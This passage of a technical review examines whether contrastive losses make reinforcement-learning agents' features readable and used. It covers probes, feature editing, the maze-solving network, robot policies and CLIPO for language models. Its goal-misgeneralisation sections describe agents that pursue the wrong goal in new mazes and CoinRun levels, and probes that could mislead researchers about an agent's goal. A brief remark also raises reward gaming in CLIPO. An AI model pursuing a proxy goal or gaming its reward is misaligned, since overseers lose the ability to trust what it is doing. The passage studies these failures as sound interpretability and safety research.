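The theory makes it plausible that linear probes will often work on contrastive features, but it doesn't guarantee this for an agent.

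### Why single entries can stay unreadable

Even when the theorem applies, it leaves $A$ undetermined, and with CURL's score there is still more freedom. Suppose we replace every vector $h$ by $Ah$, where $A$ is any matrix that has an inverse, and change the score matrix to match:

$$W' = (A^{-1})^{\top} W A^{-1}$$

The new score is then

$$(Aq)^{\top} W' (Ak) = q^{\top} W k$$

All the scores and the loss stay the same. The first layer of each head can also undo the change, so the agent can act exactly as before.

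Suppose an encoder has two entries, one for an object's position $p$ and one for its speed $v$. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

$$h_1 = \frac{p+v}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad h_2 = \frac{v-p}{\sqrt 2}$$

An object at position 0.6 with speed 0.2 now has the vector (0.57, −0.28). One at position 0.2 with speed 0.6 has (0.57, 0.28). The first entry is the same for both, so anyone who looks at it alone can't tell a slow object far along the track from a fast one near the start. A linear probe has no such difficulty, because

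$$p = \frac{h_1 - h_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad v = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

If position and speed vary independently and by the same amount, the probe reaches an $R^2$ of 1 for both, while either entry alone gives 0.5.

Zimmermann and colleagues measured the same gap. They matched each learned entry with one true variable and computed the average correlation. In three of their tests, the vectors were unbounded and the loss or the distribution of the positives had no preferred axes. The average correlation in these tests was between 44% and 60%, although the linear $R^2$ was above 99%. The scrambled data scored about 47%, so contrastive learning had let a linear probe recover the variables almost perfectly but had done little to match single entries to single variables.

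Real encoders can't rotate their features freely. With CURL's squashing function, for example, a vector of (0.9, 0.9) can't rotate by 45 degrees, because one entry would become 1.27, which is above the limit of 1. ReLUs similarly rule out rotations that would make an entry negative. The fuzzy tiling units in the maze study by Wang and colleagues restrict rotation further, because each output stands for a narrow range of one number.

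These functions distinguish the individual entries from mixtures of them, but an entry need not represent a single meaningful quantity. For example, the number that a fuzzy tiling unit divides into ranges could itself be a mixture of position and speed. The heads don't force the entries to separate such quantities either, because their first layer can use any mixture. Weight decay discourages extreme stretching of the features, but it doesn't prevent rotations, which leave the sum of squared weights unchanged.

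### Attempts to fix the axes

One solution is to measure similarity in a way that depends on the axes. If two states differ by 1 in position and by 1 in speed, the sum of the absolute differences is 2. After a 45-degree rotation, the difference is 1.41 in one entry and 0 in the other, so the sum is 1.41. The straight-line distance is 1.41 in both cases, so it can't be used to detect the rotation.

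Zimmermann and colleagues prove that a loss with a suitable distance of this kind can recover each variable in its own entry, though not the variables' order, sign or scale. The proof requires the positives to vary according to the same distance and the variables to fill a bounded region such as a box. In their tests, meeting either condition was enough for single entries to correlate at least 98% with the true variables. Those tests used artificial variables rather than an agent's observations. An agent's variables may also violate the first condition, since an object's speed determines its next position and the two don't change independently.

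Non-negative contrastive learning requires every entry in a feature vector to be zero or greater. If one group of observations has the vector (1, 0) and another has (0, 1), a 45-degree rotation is not allowed because it would make one of the four entries negative. This works only if some vectors lie on the axes, since features whose entries are always well above zero can still rotate a little. Some of the ReLU agents in the maze study combined non-negative features with a contrastive loss, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether single entries were readable.

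Shen, Tu and Shi (2025), in *Structured Contrastive Learning for Interpretable Latent Representations*, assign roles to whole blocks of entries in advance. Invariant entries should stay the same when an alteration $T$ changes the input, variant entries should change, and free entries have no constraint. The loss is

$$\frac{D\big(f_{\text{inv}}(x), f_{\text{inv}}(Tx)\big)}{\big[1+\beta\, D\big(f_{\text{var}}(x), f_{\text{var}}(Tx)\big)\big]\; D\big(f_{\text{inv}}(x), f_{\text{inv}}(x_{\text{neg}})\big)}$$

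where $D$ is 1 minus the cosine similarity and $\beta$ sets the strength of the variant part. Suppose the invariant entries are 0.1 apart for the positive pair and 0.8 apart for the negative. With $\beta = 1$, the loss is 0.125 if the variant entries are identical for the positive pair, and 0.083 if they are 0.5 apart.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on heart recordings and phone motion sensors, not on agents. In the heart test they made all 256 entries invariant, so that test provides no evidence about the partition. In the motion test, the network had to recognise six activities however someone held the phone. Its accuracy was 86.7%, compared with 84.9% for a contrastive loss without the variant part and 84.0% for altered data alone. In a second comparison, a network with no invariant entries reached 87.1%, close to the 87.7% for the best partition. The gain seems to come mainly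 from the variant term, and dividing the vector into invariant and variant blocks seems to add little.

The method also assigns meaning only to whole blocks of features. Rotating the entries within a block leaves every cosine similarity unchanged, so a person might learn that the first 32 numbers concern the activity without being able to interpret any one of them. A block may also contain information about factors assigned to other blocks. In experiments by Gui and colleagues, separate encoders for physics and goals each contained some information about the other factor.

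An agent's own actions could provide more meaningful axes. *From Pixels to Factors* (2025) presents a contrastive algorithm for reinforcement learning that is meant to give each independently controllable variable its own part of the representation. Of these approaches, only this one was designed for agents. According to the paper, some relevant variables are not controllable in a single step, or at all. In the fruit-catching game of Rakelly and colleagues, for example, the agent controls the gripper but not the fruit, and needs to know where both are.

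### Two-dimensional plots

Many papers support claims about interpretability with two-dimensional plots of the feature vectors. In *CRC-RL*, Jain, Majumder and colleagues (2023) used t-SNE, which places each vector as a point on a plane and tries to keep close neighbours together. Their agent adds two losses to CURL, one for reconstructing the image and one for matching the features of altered and original images. They plotted features from both agents after 49,000 steps on three tasks, divided the actions into five groups with a clustering algorithm, and coloured each point by its action's group. They conclude that their agent's plots have "more pristine clusters" than CURL's.

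The paper judges the grouping in its t-SNE plots by eye and reports no score. t-SNE can also change the sizes of groups and the distances between them, so a wide gap in the plot may not be wide in the original 50 dimensions. The five groups are partly arbitrary because the actions vary continuously. The actor computes its action from these vectors, so some grouping by action is likely in any agent that has learned a policy. The new agent scored higher than CURL on all six of the main tasks after 100,000 steps, so its tidier plots may just mean that it was learning faster. Both agents also have the contrastive loss, so comparing them can't show what that loss does.

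A better test would measure, over several training runs, how often a vector's nearest neighbours in the original space have similar actions. *Learning World Models through Contrastive Identification of Actions* applies a similar test to physical state, measuring how much the block's orientation differs between nearest neighbours. It reports that its contrastive features preserve several variables at once but are not the best on every such measure.

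Jain and colleagues also correlated 200 vectors from each agent with one another and found low correlations between the two agents, which they take as a sign that the new losses produce different features. But two encoders can contain the same information and differ only by a rotation. In 50 dimensions, the cosine similarity between a vector and a randomly rotated copy of it is typically within about 0.14 of zero, so two training runs of the same agent could look just as different. Fitting a linear map from one agent's features to the other's, on the same images, would avoid this problem, because its $R^2$ is 1 when the encoders differ only by a rotation.

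## Does the policy use what can be read out of its features?

A probe can show that the encoder's vector contains a quantity, but not that the agent's actions depend on it. An auxiliary loss makes it more likely that they don't, because it can train the encoder to record things that the policy never uses. To find out whether the policy uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the actions change.

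### A feature the head ignores

Suppose an agent in a corridor can move left or right, and its encoder outputs two numbers. The first, $z_1$, is positive if the goal lies to the right and negative if it lies to the left. The second, $z_2$, is the time on an on-screen clock, scaled from 0 to 1. A linear head gives each move a score:

$$s_{\text{right}} = 2z_1 + 0\,z_2, \qquad s_{\text{left}} = -2z_1 + 0\,z_2$$

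The probability of moving right is then $1/(1+e^{-4z_1})$. If $z_1$ is 0.5, the probability is 88% regardless of the clock. A linear probe for the clock still reaches an $R^2$ of 1, because it only has to copy $z_2$.

Training can leave this arrangement in place indefinitely. The actor's errors reach $z_2$ only through the head's weights on it, which are zero, so they neither strengthen the clock feature nor remove it. If the best move doesn't depend on the time, making those weights nonzero wouldn't improve the policy. The contrastive loss, however, favours keeping $z_2$, because the clock helps distinguish one moment from another. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that auxiliary tasks help most when the predicted quantity matters for solving the task and the current observation doesn't show it directly.

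In larger networks, too, what probes can read differs from what the network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image networks that count objects. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the vectors for the objects, but swapping those vectors no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, swapping them changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count.

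### Removing and editing features

The simplest test is to remove a feature. If a probe reads a quantity along the direction $w$, researchers can replace each vector's component along $w$ with the average across vectors and let the agent act. Amnesic probing (2021) works this way. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) summarises it as showing that a probe's accuracy need not match how much the information matters for behaviour.

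A more specific test is to edit the feature. To change the probe's reading by $\Delta$, one adds a multiple of $w$:

$$z' = z + \frac{\Delta}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

For example, if $w = (3, 4)$ and $\Delta = 0.5$, the edit adds (0.06, 0.08). If the policy uses the quantity in this form, it should act as though the quantity had the new value. A third test, resampling, copies the feature from another observation, so it avoids values that the network never produces on its own.

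Each test needs a control, since a large enough change in any direction can disrupt a network. An edit of the same size in a random direction shows how much of the effect comes from general disruption. An edit that has no effect is also hard to interpret, because the policy may use another copy of the same information. Suppose the corridor encoder had a third entry identical to $z_1$. A probe might read the goal's direction from the third entry while the head used $z_1$. Editing the third entry would then leave the agent's actions unchanged, even though they depend on the goal's direction.

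*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) studied π0.5, a robot policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. A linear probe predicted how much of the task remained with an $R^2$ of 0.95. The probe's output hardly changed when the researchers swapped the object named in the instruction, so it probably relied on the images alone. The researchers then edited the first layer of the language part of the network to signal 20% more progress. Probes on later layers showed no change, and the robot's actions did not become more like those from later in the task.

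Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that progress can be read out of the policy's features but can't be used to steer it. They tested only the direction they edited, on five demonstrations, so the policy could still use progress in some other form.

### The maze-solving network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports the most detailed test of this kind on a reinforcement-learning agent. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) had trained the agent's network for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using PPO without a contrastive loss. The network has 15 convolutional layers. During training, the agent was rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the top-right 5 by 5 squares of a random maze.

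When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top-right corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverged, it reached the cheese 71% of the time. Three distances, such as the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, predicted with 82% accuracy which of the two it would reach.

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid that roughly corresponds to the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected these channels and found 11 whose strongest activations followed the cheese. They then replaced these 11 channels' activations with those from other mazes. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the agent's choice, and much of that influence comes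 from the position of the cheese.

The effect is weaker on a stricter measure, the average change in action probabilities over every square in 30 mazes. Replacing the channels changed the probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese positions were random and by 0.88% when they matched. Most of the change therefore did not require moving the cheese, so the channels evidently carry more than its position. Replacing 11 randomly chosen channels changed the probabilities by 0.54% and 0.60%, respectively. The averages are small partly because most squares offer only one sensible move.

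The researchers could also redirect the agent by setting one of the 32,768 activations to a large positive value, which often made it walk to the matching part of the maze. They measured this effect by computing the geometric mean of the probabilities of each move on the direct path to a target square. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this mean averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

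These per-move probabilities make a direct walk to the target unlikely. Over a ten-step path, the chance of making no wasted moves is about 1.3% at 0.647 per move and about 2.6% at 0.695, though the agent can still arrive after a detour. Targets far from the usual route to the corner were harder to reach. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also respond to the cheese.

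Mini and colleagues also computed a vector by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector from the network's activations made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, and it often behaved as if the cheese were hidden. Adding the vector had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the corner attracted the agent there, but subtracting it did not repel the agent.

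Training on reward alone produced features that people could find by eye and that the policy partly used, so neither result requires a contrastive loss.

### The missing comparison

To find out whether a contrastive loss helps a policy use what can be read out of its features, researchers would have to train matched agents with and without the loss, edit the same quantity in both agents' features, and compare how much their actions change to match the edited value. No published study appears to have done this.

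The experiments that come closest to testing whether the policy uses these features, such as the one by van den Oord and colleagues, compare only scores. *CoBERL* (2021) reports higher scores on Atari and DeepMind Lab with its contrastive loss than without it, except for the median score on a reduced set of Atari games. A higher score could mean that the policy uses features the loss added, or that the loss helped the network learn sooner the same features it would have learned without it.

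In an experiment in CURL's appendix, Srinivas and colleagues used crops only for the contrastive loss and trained the actor and critic on unaltered images. After 500,000 steps, the average score was about twice that of plain SAC. The actor and critic must have benefited from something the contrastive loss did to the encoder, but the experiment can't show which features they used.

An auxiliary loss can instead depend on how the policy uses the features. PiSCO, from *Policy-Induced Self-Supervision Improves Representation Finetuning in Visual RL* (2023), compares observations through the policy's output rather than through their vectors. In the corridor, two images that differ only in the clock already get the same action probabilities, so such a loss would not push $z_2$ to change. PiSCO clearly outperformed CURL and SimSiam when agents transferred from walking to running and from standing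 to hopping. The paper suggests that matching vectors can merge states that look alike but require different actions, such as being 14 or 15 pixels from an obstacle. This explanation remains a hypothesis, since these comparisons, too, measure only scores.

### Gaze on the Prize

Some researchers try to make the agent's decisions visible by having it learn where to look. In *Gaze on the Prize*, Lee, Chuang and colleagues (2025) added a small module to an agent that controls a simulated robot arm. The encoder turns the camera image into a grid of features, and the module outputs five numbers that define an oval on this grid. Features near the oval's centre stay almost unchanged, while those far away shrink towards zero, before they all reach the actor and critic.

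A contrastive loss trains the module to choose this region. For each anchor, the method finds 16 stored observations with similar features. It takes a positive from those that led to a higher return than the anchor and a negative from those that led to a lower one. The loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; D(z_a, z_+) - D(z_a, z_-) + 0.5\big)$$

where $D$ is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the vectors after the gaze has been applied. If the positive is 0.3 away and the negative 0.4, the loss is 0.4. If shifting the gaze to another object raises the second distance to 0.9, the loss falls to 0. The idea is that when two scenes look alike but turn out differently, whatever distinguishes them probably matters.

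The choice of pairs doesn't implement this idea consistently. Take two similar scenes with returns of 5 and 8. If the first is the anchor, the second can be its positive, and the loss pulls them together. If the second is the anchor, the first can be its negative, and the loss pushes them apart.

Unlike CURL's loss, this one has no direct effect on the encoder, because the method stores features without their gradients. The encoder learns only from the reinforcement-learning loss, although the gaze affects what it learns.

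With PPO, the full method reached 50% success on a task with a T-shaped block 1.87 times as fast as the same agent without a gaze. The gaze alone gave a factor of 1.17, so most of this gain came from the contrastive loss. On poking a cube with a peg, the full method was 2.52 times as fast as the plain agent. On the easiest tasks, the loss made little difference. Each result is an average of only three runs. On the T-block task, the factor fell to 1.25 when the researchers applied the loss at every second update. The method also needs returns that vary, so it has little to learn from when rewards are very rare.

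Lee and colleagues compared their method with CURL on five tasks, using SAC. CURL was competitive on some tasks, including placing a sphere, and weaker on others, while their method improved on plain SAC more consistently. The comparison doesn't show which contrastive loss is better, because it didn't include a SAC agent with the gaze module but no contrastive loss. The gaze module itself may account for the advantage.

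Unlike a heat map drawn afterwards, the gaze map is part of the computation, since the image features reach the actor only after the gaze has weighted them. The map therefore reveals something about the decision, but it doesn't show which of the weighted features the actor uses. If the oval covers both the gripper and a block, the agent might be responding to either. The module processes the whole grid before choosing the oval's position, so the position can also carry information, and the actor could in principle respond to something outside the oval that caused it to move.

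Perturbing the image would test this. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019) describes such a check for an earlier attention agent. It blurred one spot at a time and measured the change in the action probabilities:

$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\pi(X'_{i,j}) - \pi(X)\|^2$$

$X$ is the original frame and $X'_{i,j}$ is the frame with a blur at position $(i,j)$. If a blur changes the probabilities of two actions from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.5 each, the score is 0.04. The spots with high scores matched the attention map well. Lee and colleagues report no such check and leave the reader to judge their example maps. This is common. According to *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), studies of such maps typically inspect one agent in a few situations.

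### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

The difference between features containing information and the policy using it matters most in goal misgeneralisation, where an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. For example, the maze agent still finds its way through unfamiliar mazes, but it often goes to the corner where the cheese was during training.

Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in CoinRun, where the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. The actor and the critic had learned different substitutes for the goal. The critic gave the highest values to positions just before the end wall, with or without a coin. When they made the wall permeable, the actor went straight through it in all 114 cases.

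In another maze, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that this was weak evidence of a preference for colour over shape, because shrinking the image for the agent erased the red line about half the time.

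One study trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze where both objects were always visible, and traced much of the agents' behaviour to colour channels. Yellow consists of red and green, so an agent can detect a yellow line through either channel. Agents that relied on red would hardly detect a green line and would choose the yellow gem. Agents that relied on green could detect both objects, and apparently preferred the line. Which channel an agent used was arbitrary and could change with the random seed. The explanation is incomplete, since a preference for green over red lines accounted for only 56% of the variation in one of the other choices.

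Brown and Young (2026) also found that agents do not always prefer colour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, they trained 108 agents to find objects of various shapes and colours, then offered them pairs of objects in new mazes. Shape tended to influence the agents' choices more than colour. When agents were trained in two stages with different goals, the first goal continued to affect their behaviour after the second stage.

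### Could a contrastive loss reveal the wrong goal?

If a contrastive loss made the positions of the cheese and the corner easy to read from the agent's features, a probe would find both positions regardless of which one the agent was pursuing. In the maze-solving network, the 11 channels tracked the cheese even when the agent ignored it. A researcher who successfully probed for the intended goal could therefore wrongly conclude that the agent was pursuing it.

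Clear features could still make it easier to test a policy by editing its representation. Researchers could change the cheese's position in the representation, leave everything else alone, and see whether the agent changes course. In a simulator, though, they can simply move the cheese itself. *ReCCoVER* (2022) describes a test that changes the state in this way, setting individual features to new values and checking how the policy performs when the usual correlations no longer hold. Editing the representation would be most useful where researchers can't produce the observation they need.

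Another option is a policy that people can read directly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a decision-tree policy for a small grid world with a fixed goal. The tree showed that the agent had not learned the general goal, and tests with moved goals confirmed this. Such a tree shows what the action depends on, but it is readable only if its inputs have known meanings, which the entries of a contrastive encoder's output usually lack.

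### Could it prevent the wrong goal?

A contrastive loss could help by keeping information about the intended goal in the features. An encoder trained on reward alone could discard information about the cheese if heading for the corner always earned the reward. If the contrastive loss preserved that information, the policy head could learn to use it from a few later examples, without any change to the encoder.

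This argument is weaker if the cheese is in the same corner in every training image, because the cheese then can't help to tell one image from another and the contrastive loss provides no signal for encoding it. If its position varies within a small region, it helps a little, but the walls already identify the maze. The loss also doesn't favour one colour channel over the other, because either one is enough to locate a yellow line.

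The stronger objection is that a loss without access to reward can't indicate which goal the designer intended. Suppose one reward function rewards reaching the cheese and another rewards reaching the corner, and the cheese is always in the corner during training. Observations and rewards are then identical under both functions, so $L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda L_{\text{contrastive}}$ is too. With the same random seed, training would produce the same agent whichever goal the designer had in mind. Pairs based on returns would not help, since the returns are also identical. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a related formal result that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one.

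A contrastive loss can still change which goal the agent learns, because it makes some features easier to use than others. The designer can exploit this by altering the colours in positive pairs, which would push the encoder towards shape. That helps if the intended goal is "the line" and harms if it is "the yellow object", so the information about the goal comes from the designer's choice of alterations. Any test of this effect would need many seeds, since Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that changing the seed alone could reverse an agent's preference.

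Changing the training levels addresses the ambiguity. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tests methods that favour levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. An agent that runs to the corner does badly when the cheese is elsewhere, so levels with the cheese elsewhere should appear more often. In grid worlds, these methods were more robust than choosing levels at random, but they did not always find the ideal policy.

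Once the cheese moves in even a few levels, its position helps to distinguish images and also predicts reward, so adding a contrastive loss might reduce the number of such levels an agent needs to learn to seek the cheese. To test this, one could train CoinRun agents with and without the loss, moving the coin in several different percentages of levels, all below 2%.

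## What changes when the policy starts from a pretrained model?

Most of the agents described so far learned to process images from scratch. In 2026, robot and language policies often start from a large network already trained on huge collections of images or text. Such a network gives different images clearly different vectors before the policy has earned any reward, so a contrastive loss is no longer needed to stop the features from collapsing early in training. The loss can still change which differences the features emphasise.

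Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) show why a contrastive loss might be useful for a pretrained model in *Contrastive Representation Regularization for Vision-Language-Action Models*. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They plotted a pretrained vision-language model's features for images of a robot opening overhead doors in several simulated kitchens. The images grouped by what stood in front of the robot, such as a stove or a wide worktop, rather than by how far the arm had got in opening the door. The arm moves in much the same way in every kitchen, so these features emphasise a difference that hardly affects the next action.

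### Matching features to robot poses

Their remedy, Robot State-aware Contrastive Loss (RS-CL), appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They added it to GR00T N1.5, a robot policy from NVIDIA. A training step works as follows:

1. The vision-language model, which stays frozen, turns the instruction and the images from two or three cameras into a long sequence of vectors.
2. The method appends one learnable vector, the summary token, and a small trainable network called the adapter processes the whole sequence.
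3. The adapter's outputs for the images and text go to the action decoder, which also receives the robot's pose. The output for the summary token goes through a small projection network and becomes a vector $z$ of 128 numbers.
4. The method blanks out the part of the sequence that came from one randomly chosen camera, then runs the adapter and projection again to get a second vector, $\tilde z$.
5. The contrastive loss compares every $z$ in the batch with every $\tilde z$.

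Blanking out a camera after the large model has run avoids a second pass through that model. Training took about 2% longer with the loss than without it.

Ordinary InfoNCE would treat the two vectors from the same moment as the positive pair and all other moments as equally negative. RS-CL uses graded weights instead. If $b_i$ is the robot's pose in example $i$ (the position, orientation and opening of its gripper), the loss is

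$$L_{\text{RS-CL}} = -\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} \log \frac{e^{s(z_i,\tilde z_j)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s(z_i,\tilde z_k)/\tau}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{-\|b_i-b_j\|/\beta}}{\sum_k e^{-\|b_i-b_k\|/\beta}}$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity and $\tau$ and $\beta$ are constants. Suppose a batch has three examples, and their poses are 0, 0.5 and 2 away from the anchor's. With $\beta = 1$, the weights are 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08, so the example with a similar pose counts as a partial positive.

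The loss is lowest when the softmax over similarities equals the weights, which means

$$s(z_i,\tilde z_j) = c_i - \frac{\tau}{\beta}\,\|b_i-b_j\|$$

for some constant $c_i$. At the paper's settings of $\tau = 0.2$ and $\beta = 1$, the ideal similarity falls by 0.2 for each unit of distance between poses. Unlike CURL's pairs, these weights therefore specify how far apart any two moments should be.

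The full objective is the action loss plus $\lambda L_{\text{RS-CL}}$, and $\lambda$ falls smoothly from 1 to 0 over training. By the end, only the action loss remains, so the contrastive loss can affect the final policy only by changing the path that training takes.

### Results on robots

RoboCasa-Kitchen is a set of 24 simulated kitchen tasks, and LIBERO is another set of simulated manipulation tasks.

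| Test | Success without RS-CL | Success with RS-CL |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa-Kitchen, 300 demonstrations | 65.7% | 69.7% |
| RoboCasa-Kitchen, 100 demonstrations | 63.9% | 67.2% |
| RoboCasa-Kitchen, 30 demonstrations | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| LIBERO | 95.7% | 96.4% |
| Real robot arm | 45.0% | 58.3% |

Each RoboCasa score comes from 1,200 trials, so the four-point difference in the first row has a standard error of about two points, before counting variation between training runs. The real-robot gain is larger but no more certain. If each of the five tasks had 24 trials, the percentages would correspond to 54 and 70 successes out of 120.

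The best evidence comes from a test with 30 demonstrations, which Kim and colleagues repeated with three random seeds. Every run with the contrastive loss scored higher (54.7%, 51.3% and 53.0%) than every run without it (49.2%, 48.8% and 48.2%). In the single-run comparison by task, about three quarters of the gain came from the eight pick-and-place tasks, where success rose from about 30% to 41.5%. Success did not improve on tasks that involve opening or closing something.

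Two other contrastive losses, which pair images by time instead of pose, reached success rates of 50.0% and 50.3% with 30 demonstrations and needed about 2.6 times as much computation as RS-CL. RS-CL's weakest seed was only one point ahead of them, so its advantage in success rate is less certain than its advantage in computation.

### Pose weights, masking and decay

The ablations with 300 demonstrations suggest that the choice of pairs still matters when the features are already rich. Plain InfoNCE with the same camera masking scored 67.3%, between the 65.7% baseline and the 69.7% of the full method. Weights based on similar next actions, an idea close to the action-based pairs of Celemin and colleagues, scored 66.7% and 66.8%. Kim and colleagues think that actions are a less reliable guide because several actions can be right in the same situation. But differences of one or two points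 between single runs can't confirm that ranking.

Masking appears to be essential. With pose weights but no masking, the policy scored 65.3%, slightly below the baseline. The masked features go only to the contrastive loss, never to the action decoder, so this result does not show that the benefit comes from augmentation alone. But the experiments lack a control policy that has no contrastive loss and trains its action decoder on masked features. Such training could make the policy more robust to a blocked camera, which is one of the benefits the researchers attribute to RS-CL.

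Reducing $\lambda$ over time also seemed to help. With 30 demonstrations, the decaying weight scored 53.0%, compared with 50.7% and 51.0% for fixed weights of 1 and 0.5.

How much the loss helps may depend on how much of the network it can change. In a separate experiment, Kim and colleagues attached a new action decoder to SigLIP2, a general-purpose pretrained vision-language model. RS-CL raised success on RoboCasa from 2.0% to 2.6% when they froze SigLIP2, and from 4.0% to 14.1% when they trained it along with the decoder. But freezing the backbone does not always limit the gain so severely, since RS-CL raised success from 9.1% to 17.3% with a frozen seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL.

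### More than a plot

Kim and colleagues support their plots with measurements. They replayed the same arm movements in different kitchens, divided each movement into 32 phases, and predicted the phase of each image from its five nearest neighbours in feature space. They used a similar test to predict which of four groups of scenes an image came from.

| Features | Task phase | Scene group |
|---|---|---|
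| Pretrained model | 1.2% | 99.6% |
| After training on actions alone | 20.3% | not reported |
| After training with RS-CL | 22.9% | 93.6% |
| The robot's pose itself | 25.6% | 53.1% |

The largest change, from 1.2% to 20.3%, occurs without a contrastive loss. RS-CL adds another 2.6 points, which closes about half of the remaining gap to the pose itself. The features also lose a little information about the scene, but we can't tell which loss removed it without a score for the policy trained on actions alone.

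Another measurement compares each example's neighbours in feature space with its neighbours in pose. The two sets overlapped more with RS-CL than without it. The loss optimises something close to this overlap, so the result mainly confirms that the effect reaches the features the decoder receives and lasts after $\lambda$ has fallen to zero. This is useful to confirm because the loss acts on the summary token and affects the decoder's input features only through the adapter's shared weights.

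None of these tests shows why the robot succeeds more often. The action decoder already receives the arm's pose as a separate input. RS-CL might help by making the image features depend less on the kitchen, or by making it easier for the decoder to combine them with the pose. To test the first explanation, researchers could change only the background and compare how much the predicted movements change in policies trained with and without the loss.

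### From imitation to reinforcement learning

RS-CL trains policies on demonstrations, but its contrastive term needs only images and poses, so a reinforcement-learning agent could compute it from stored experience. Reinforcement learning could also fine-tune an imitation policy trained with RS-CL, much as Zou and colleagues used PPO to fine-tune policies trained with a dispersive loss.

The gains may not carry over to reinforcement learning. Suppose the arm is in the same pose in two images, but the cup is on the left in one and the right in the other. The pose weights treat these images as the best possible match, although the robot should move in opposite directions. In imitation, the demonstrated actions correct this at every step. An agent with sparse rewards gets little such correction, so its features could lose the position of the cup. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the loss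 ignores object positions and contact forces.

The decaying weight $\lambda$ is another difficulty. In imitation, the action loss provides a useful signal from the first step. But if a reinforcement-learning agent finds its first reward late in training, $\lambda$ may already be close to zero when the policy begins to improve.

### Rewarding similar solutions in language models

*CLIPO* (Cui, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies reinforcement learning to language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model answers questions whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems. The observation is the question plus the text the model has written so far, and each action is the next token, a word or part of a word. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

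A widely used algorithm for this setting, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has no critic. It samples a group of attempts at each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then raises the probability of attempts with a positive result and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. An attempt that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning gets as much credit as a sound one.

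CLIPO tries to separate them by assuming that correct solutions to a question resemble each other, while errors are more random. It averages the model's last hidden states (the vectors from which it predicts each next token) over a whole attempt. A linear contrastive head then maps this average to a vector of 512 or 2,048 numbers. For each correct attempt, another correct attempt at the same question is the positive, and the rest of the group, typically 16 attempts in all, supplies the negatives. CLIPO applies InfoNCE to these vectors and turns the loss into an extra reward:

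$$r' = r + \max(-0.2\,L_{\text{contrastive}},\,-0.5)$$

The loss is never negative, so the extra reward is a penalty for being unlike other correct attempts. Suppose two attempts out of four are correct and have contrastive losses of 1 and 2. Their rewards fall from 1 to 0.8 and 0.6, and the wrong attempts presumably stay at 0, since the loss is defined only for correct ones. GRPO then rescales the four rewards to 1.26, 0.70, −0.98 and −0.98. Without the penalty, they would be 1, 1, −1 and −1.

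Only one correct attempt serves as the positive at a time, so the negatives include the other correct attempts as well as the wrong ones. If eight correct attempts all had the same vector, each would still have a loss of about 2. This equal penalty does no harm by itself, because GRPO's rescaling cancels it. A more serious problem is that a valid but unusual solution gets less credit than a common one. Cui and colleagues report only the accuracy of single answers, so we can't tell whether the model's solutions became less varied.

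### Does the contrastive gradient reach the hidden states?

The contrastive loss could change the hidden states in two ways. Its gradient could pass through the head into the language model, as CURL's gradient passes into the encoder. Or the loss could affect the model only through the reward, which is a number and carries no gradient of its own.

The method's equations suggest that the contrastive loss affects the language model only through the reward. Cui and colleagues optimise the head's weights on the contrastive loss and train the language model on the modified reward. But they also write that the head and the model learn "jointly", which could mean that the contrastive loss updates the model directly as well, and they do not state whether they block the gradient between the two.

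If CLIPO's contrastive objective affects the model only through the reward, it changes which attempts the model learns to repeat, and the hidden states change only as a by-product. This differs from training the encoder with an auxiliary loss, as in $L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda L_{\text{aux}}$. The model could earn more reward by writing all its solutions in the same style, without representing the mathematics any differently.

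A t-SNE plot of the contrastive head's outputs shows correct and wrong attempts mixed together at the start of training and partly separated after three epochs. The head learns to separate them even if the model's hidden states stay the same, so the plot doesn't settle whether CLIPO changes those states. A better test would probe the hidden states directly, in models trained with and without CLIPO, on the same set of written solutions.

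### CLIPO's scores

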